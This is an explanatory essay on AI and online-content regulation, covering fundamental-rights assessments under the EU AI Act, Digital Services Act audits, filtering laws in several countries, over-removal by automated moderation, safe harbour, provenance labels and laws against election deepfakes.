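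Article 27 of the AI Act usually would not require a private employer that screens job applicants to assess the impact on fundamental rights, although the act treats hiring software as high-risk. The article also exempts AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. The maker of the Kenyan chatbot would have no duty under Article 27 even if it launched the product in France. Another part of the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", but it doesn't require them to publish a human rights assessment before launch.

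Article 27 requires the organisations it covers to send their results to a regulator, but not to publish anything. Public authorities must put a summary in an EU database, but the entries for policing and migration are not public. Freedom House asked companies to publish their assessments so that outsiders could check them, and much of that benefit is lost under Article 27.

None of this applies yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an older credit-scoring system without assessing it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

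*AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that companies will rush products to market before the deadline. ECNL does welcome the survival of the assessments, which some companies had wanted to abolish. Under the new text, organisations can reuse relevant parts of the data protection assessments required by EU privacy law, but they still have to consider other rights. This matters because, as Nonnecke and Dawson point out, data protection assessments focus on personal data and individuals and can miss harm to groups.

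### Evidence from the Digital Services Act

For content on platforms, Freedom House calls the EU's Digital Services Act "a promising model", partly because it uses coregulation. The act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks to fundamental rights, and reduce them. The companies choose how to reduce the risks, independent auditors check their measures, and the European Commission can fine them. According to ECNL and Access Now, these risk duties began on 25 August 2023 for the first companies, but making them effective "remains a challenge".

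The public first saw the results in November 2024, about fifteen months later, which was too late to be of much use to voters. In March 2025 a coalition, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, concluded that the platforms had written mostly about users' harmful posts and too little about their own design, such as the algorithms that determine what people see. It also found little data on whether the safeguards worked and little sign that the companies had consulted the people affected.

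The audits have a related weakness, because platforms choose and pay their auditors. Under the EU's rules, platforms also give auditors the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance. The law limits the conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the audit's result. When an audit finds problems, the platform has a month to set out what it will do about them or justify doing something else. These requirements go further than anything anyone can demand under a voluntary commitment.

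Enforcement has produced the clearest result so far. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The act requires platforms to submit an assessment before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, and the Commission opened a case because TikTok had not done so. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. Requiring an assessment before launch, and intervening when a company skips it, is close to what Freedom House wants for AI. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has also been solely responsible for supervising AI systems built into these very large services, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

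### Keeping assessments from becoming paperwork

A company that assesses its own product has a reason to find little wrong with it. Nonnecke and Dawson worry that assessments could become "smokescreens", especially if developers can call a system low-risk to avoid scrutiny. Compulsory assessments can also fail. Canada has required federal agencies to assess automated decision systems since 2020, but by 2022 the government had published few of the results and faced criticism for not enforcing the rule.

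Nonnecke and Dawson recommend that independent examiners take over in some cases, such as after a serious incident. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* sets out a five-phase process, mainly for public authorities. Such guidance helps officials who want to do the work well, but it will do little about a company that wants to do it badly, so the TikTok case is more encouraging than any template. Publication, outside examiners and a regulator who can stop a launch each make a dishonest assessment riskier for the company.

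Assessments also require people who understand the countries involved, so Freedom House asks companies to employ regional and country specialists who work with local civil society groups. It also opposes automated removal of content "without the opportunity for meaningful human review". This wording would let software remove a post first and a person check it on appeal, which is probably the only workable arrangement on a large platform. Using software also means moderators see fewer of the most disturbing images. But software makes more mistakes with slang and with languages other than English, so the reviewer needs to know the language.

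Finally, Freedom House wants independent researchers to be able to study what companies' products do. Social media companies used to offer some data voluntarily, an arrangement that the Mozilla Foundation's *Recommendations to the European Commission* calls "fraught and fragile". X put its data behind a paywall in 2023, and in August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists used to track popular posts. The Digital Services Act made researcher access a legal duty, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. Freedom House was still calling for researcher access and trust and safety staff two years after the 2023 report, according to CADE's *Freedom on the Net 2025*.

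Researchers' access will be harder to arrange for chatbots than for public posts, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. To find out what a chatbot told Kenyan voters, researchers would need either the company's records with users' identities removed or volunteers willing to share their chats.

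## How can laws on AI and online content go wrong?

Freedom House wants governments to regulate technology companies, but governments carried out much of the censorship described in its 2023 report through such regulation. Their laws often target a real harm, such as incitement to violence, but cover much more. Freedom House objects mainly to vague categories of forbidden speech and to removal deadlines so short that only software can meet them.

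### Laws that force companies to filter

India's IT Rules for online platforms combine vague categories of speech with automated monitoring. According to Freedom House, large platforms must use AI-based tools to look for speech that could undermine public order, decency, morality or the country's sovereignty, and for anything officials have already ordered removed. In early 2023, the authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to block a BBC documentary in India. The film covered communal violence in Gujarat when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state. Freedom House concludes that the platforms then had to scan for other posts that shared the film.

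The IT Rules are a little milder than this summary. They require that platforms "shall endeavour" to use automated tools, with human oversight, and for previously removed material they cover only "exactly identical" copies. A full copy of the documentary would match, but a student's review with a thirty-second clip should not. Still, a platform that wants to avoid trouble with the government has little reason to keep the review up.

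Vietnam's August 2022 regulations require platforms to remove "toxic" content within one day of a notice, and the Ministry of Public Security can block those that don't. The authorities have since explicitly told companies to use AI to remove such content. They have also reportedly made Meta remove all criticism of certain Communist Party officials, which suggests that "toxic" can include political criticism. Nigeria introduced a 48-hour limit in October 2022, but Freedom House could not establish how far the government had enforced it after the February 2023 election.

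China's censorship of chatbots begins with their training data, which must be true, accurate, objective and diverse, as the Communist Party defines those words. Chatbots must also promote "core socialist values", and Chinese ones have refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and repeated the party's claims about Taiwan. Someone who gets an evasive answer from a chatbot may never learn what the developer left out, whereas the author of a deleted post can at least notice and complain. Freedom House similarly argues that automated moderation hides the state's role in censorship, which makes public anger less likely.

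The Chinese and Vietnamese laws worked as intended, since both governments wanted censorship, and better drafting would not have helped. They matter to democracies because a well-meaning parliament can write equally vague terms and short deadlines into law, and a later government can then use them against its critics.

### Why platforms remove lawful posts

Suppose that users publish 10 million posts on a platform in one day and that 0.1% of them are illegal. The platform uses a filter that catches 95% of the illegal posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the lawful ones. (These figures are illustrative.)

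| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Lawful posts | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |

More than ten of every eleven posts the filter removes are lawful, even though it sounds accurate, because lawful posts far outnumber illegal ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of lawful posts, it would still remove 9,990 of them, slightly more than the number of illegal posts it catches.

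People could check the flagged posts before the platform removes them. At two minutes each, checking the 109,400 posts would take about 3,650 hours. To finish within a day, the platform would need more than 450 moderators working eight-hour shifts every day, and they would need to know the relevant languages and laws. A vague law also makes each decision slower, because a moderator can recognise a beheading faster than a threat to "morality".

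Liability then pushes the platform towards removing posts. If leaving up an illegal post costs it $1,000 in fines and removing a lawful one costs ten cents in lost advertising, the cheapest policy is to remove any post with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being illegal. Most of the harm falls on users whose lawful posts are removed.

Some evidence suggests that platforms remove a lot of lawful speech. *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, examined comments deleted from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the sample. But platforms also delete spam and insults under their own rules, and page owners delete comments they dislike, so the study can't show how many deletions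 the law caused.

### Safe harbour and the courts

Freedom House wants platforms to keep their safe harbour for most of what users post, so that they have less incentive to over-remove. It also wants to preserve "good Samaritan" rules, which let platforms take down objectionable material in good faith. It says judges should decide what is illegal, and restrictions on speech should be necessary and proportionate. Under such a law, the platform in the example could let its filter remove only the clearest cases and send doubtful ones to a person, without risking a fine for each mistake.

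France's Constitutional Council used similar reasoning in June 2020. Parliament had passed a law giving platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal hate speech after a complaint, and one hour to remove terrorist content or child abuse images after an order from the authorities. The council struck down both deadlines. It found that the 24-hour rule would encourage platforms to delete whatever people reported, legal or not, and that one hour left no time to get a ruling from a judge.

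But courts can't rule on 10,000 illegal posts a day, and Freedom House doesn't explain how its proposal would work at that scale. The proposal makes most sense as a limit on governments. A ministry that wants a post removed should have to persuade a judge, while platforms remain free to enforce their own rules. Even the EU's Digital Services Act, which Freedom House praises, leaves many initial decisions to companies. A platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows a post is illegal and doesn't act quickly, so its staff must often judge legality before any court does.

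Critics of safe harbour are also right to worry about victims. A woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her cannot wait months for a judge, and a platform with no liability may ignore her. Freedom House asks for protection for "most" content, but it does not say what the exceptions should be or whether safe harbour should cover chatbots. The protection it describes covers material from users and other third parties, whereas a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system.

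### The argument about TikTok

Blocking a whole service removes even more lawful speech than a filter does. In May 2023 Montana passed a law to keep TikTok out of app stores in the state, and members of Congress proposed bills that would let the president ban it nationwide. Freedom House accepted that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, raised serious concerns about human rights and national security. But it argued that a ban would restrict the speech of millions of Americans and encourage other governments to block platforms. China could still get Americans' data from other sources, such as data brokers. Freedom House preferred a privacy law, better data security, transparency and mandatory risk assessments for all platforms.

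These measures would protect data in general better than a ban would. They are less convincing against the worry that Beijing could order ByteDance to change what Americans see, since a company that feared its own government might break American rules and hide it. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the business in January 2026.

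### Urgency and haste

Freedom House's essay calls a well-designed regulatory framework for AI "urgently necessary". The essay and the recommendations warn about overbroad rules and short deadlines for removing content, but neither warns generally against passing AI laws quickly.

In Hendrix's interview *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression* (2023), Allie Funk, who co-wrote the essay, took the quick turn to regulation as evidence that "we're actually making a lot of progress". Funk recalled that people had taken years to start talking about regulating social media, whereas many wanted rules for generative AI within a year of ChatGPT's release. Funk was praising how soon people had recognised the problem, not recommending that parliaments skip hearings.

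The 2026 edition expresses more concern about rushed laws, though mainly those requiring age checks on social media. Vesteinsson writes that policymakers have pursued these laws "at full speed" since Australia's ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025. In one early survey, 85% of Australian children under 16 said they still used social media. Companies had begun to collect face scans and identity documents, so users took on a privacy risk for a benefit that was still uncertain. An AI law passed in a hurry could fail in the same way, but Freedom House does not draw that conclusion.

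### Do labels and provenance help?

Some of Freedom House's own recommendations call for rules about speech, so they deserve the same scrutiny. It asked the EU to make companies label AI-generated media, and it asked companies to use cryptographic signatures and agree on a common way to record provenance.

A signature works roughly like a tamper-proof seal. When someone makes a picture with an AI tool, the tool computes a short code, called a hash, from the file and attaches a statement of how and when it made the picture. It then signs both with a secret key belonging to the company behind the tool. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the statement came from that company. If someone later alters the picture, its hash changes and the check fails.

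A signature shows who vouched for a file, but not whether the scene in it happened. A missing signature proves very little, because screenshots usually lose the signature and someone who runs an open-source model can avoid signing anything. If people come to treat unsigned material as fake, they will also distrust genuine leaks, such as the recordings that Palanivel Thiagarajan dismissed as machine-made. Including names in the signed record could endanger people who film the police, so any standard would have to let people leave out their names.

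Platforms also have to read a video's provenance data and show it to users. For *We Uploaded a Fake Video to 8 Social Apps* (2025), the *Washington Post* posted an AI-generated video that carried this data. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where many would miss it.

Visible AI labels affect people, but not quite as legislators might hope. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain for *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (2024). Participants rated a headline as less accurate when it had an AI label, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had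 about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments changed participants' views about as much with an AI label as without one.

Neither experiment tested a fake video of a politician, where knowing that AI made the images matters much more. But a label that makes people doubt true and false statements alike is a poor tool against disinformation, and is better suited to telling people that an event they seem to be watching never happened.

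Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires two kinds of disclosure. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated, and organisations that publish deepfakes must tell the audience that the content is artificial. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so it is too early to know how well they work.

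The article has some sensible protections for speech. The makers of an obviously satirical film can disclose their deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil it. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. But the duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes a deepfake of a speech as a prank doesn't have to label it, even if millions of people see it.

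### Fake candidates and free speech

Freedom House asked the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, to stop parties, political committees and candidates from using AI-generated or manipulated imagery in advertising to intentionally misrepresent candidates. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule, saying that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" applies whatever technology a campaign uses. But that ban mainly concerns campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent. It probably would not cover the fabricated pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, because the video containing them openly attacked Trump.

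California went much further that month with a law against "materially deceptive" election content, which applied to ordinary people as well as campaigns. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. The law allowed parody only with a label as large as the biggest text in the video, which would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. He also ruled against a companion law that made large platforms remove or label such content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal safe harbour.

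Free-speech critics of these laws argue that voters should judge political claims for themselves, and that officials who can punish "deceptive" speech will be tempted to punish their opponents. They add that candidates can answer a lie and sue for defamation. Defenders reply that nobody can answer a convincing fake released the night before a vote, and that a court victory two years later won't change the result.

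Freedom House's proposal is easier to defend than California's law because it covers only intentional misrepresentation in advertising by campaigns. It would not have applied to Kohls. It still needs an exception for satire, since candidates also mock each other, and even then a court might reject it.

A rule limited to AI could also miss ordinary editing, depending on how broadly a regulator read "manipulated". Before Turkey's 2023 election, a widely shared video used spliced clips to make an outlawed Kurdish militant group appear to support the opposition candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. President Erdoğan promoted the video as substantially true while seeming to accept that someone might have doctored it. Ordinary editing can mislead voters as badly as AI can, so a rule based on whether content is deceptive would make more sense than one based on the tool used to make it.

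### What narrow AI laws had done by 2026

By the 2026 edition, many governments had moved from general AI frameworks to laws on particular problems. Vesteinsson finds that these laws addressed real harms but that officials abused some of them. The edition gives examples but does not count how many laws were abused.

Laws against sexual deepfakes are the best argument for a narrow approach, because it is much clearer whether a woman consented than whether a post threatens public order. In February 2026 Britain extended its offence of creating or commissioning intimate images without consent to cover AI tools, and it investigated X's chatbot Grok after the platform failed to remove such images. Vesteinsson also welcomes the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to distribute such images. Since May 2026 the act has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Fast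 removal helps victims, but civil society groups warn that the act has too few safeguards against false reports. A false report could get a lawful picture taken down because the platform had no time to check it.

A set of rules in India combines a measure that Freedom House had asked for with one that it had warned about. Since 20 February 2026, platforms there have had to put prominent labels on AI-generated content. They must also remove content flagged by the authorities within three hours, down from 36, and Vesteinsson reports that this applies whether or not AI made the content. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its safe harbour, according to a commentary in the Overseas Press Club of America's *Press Freedom*, which calls the rule a "kill switch" for journalism. Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance* (2026) describes a civil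 society report that raises similar concerns about censorship. The government could have required labels without the three-hour limit, which rarely leaves enough time to find a lawyer and go to court.

The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate someone's face or voice without permission, or to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. The law has an explicit exception for journalism, but in May 2026 the authorities used it to arrest two online journalists. According to Vesteinsson, this was apparently because they had covered a gang's video that alleged corruption by the state governor, who called the video AI-generated.
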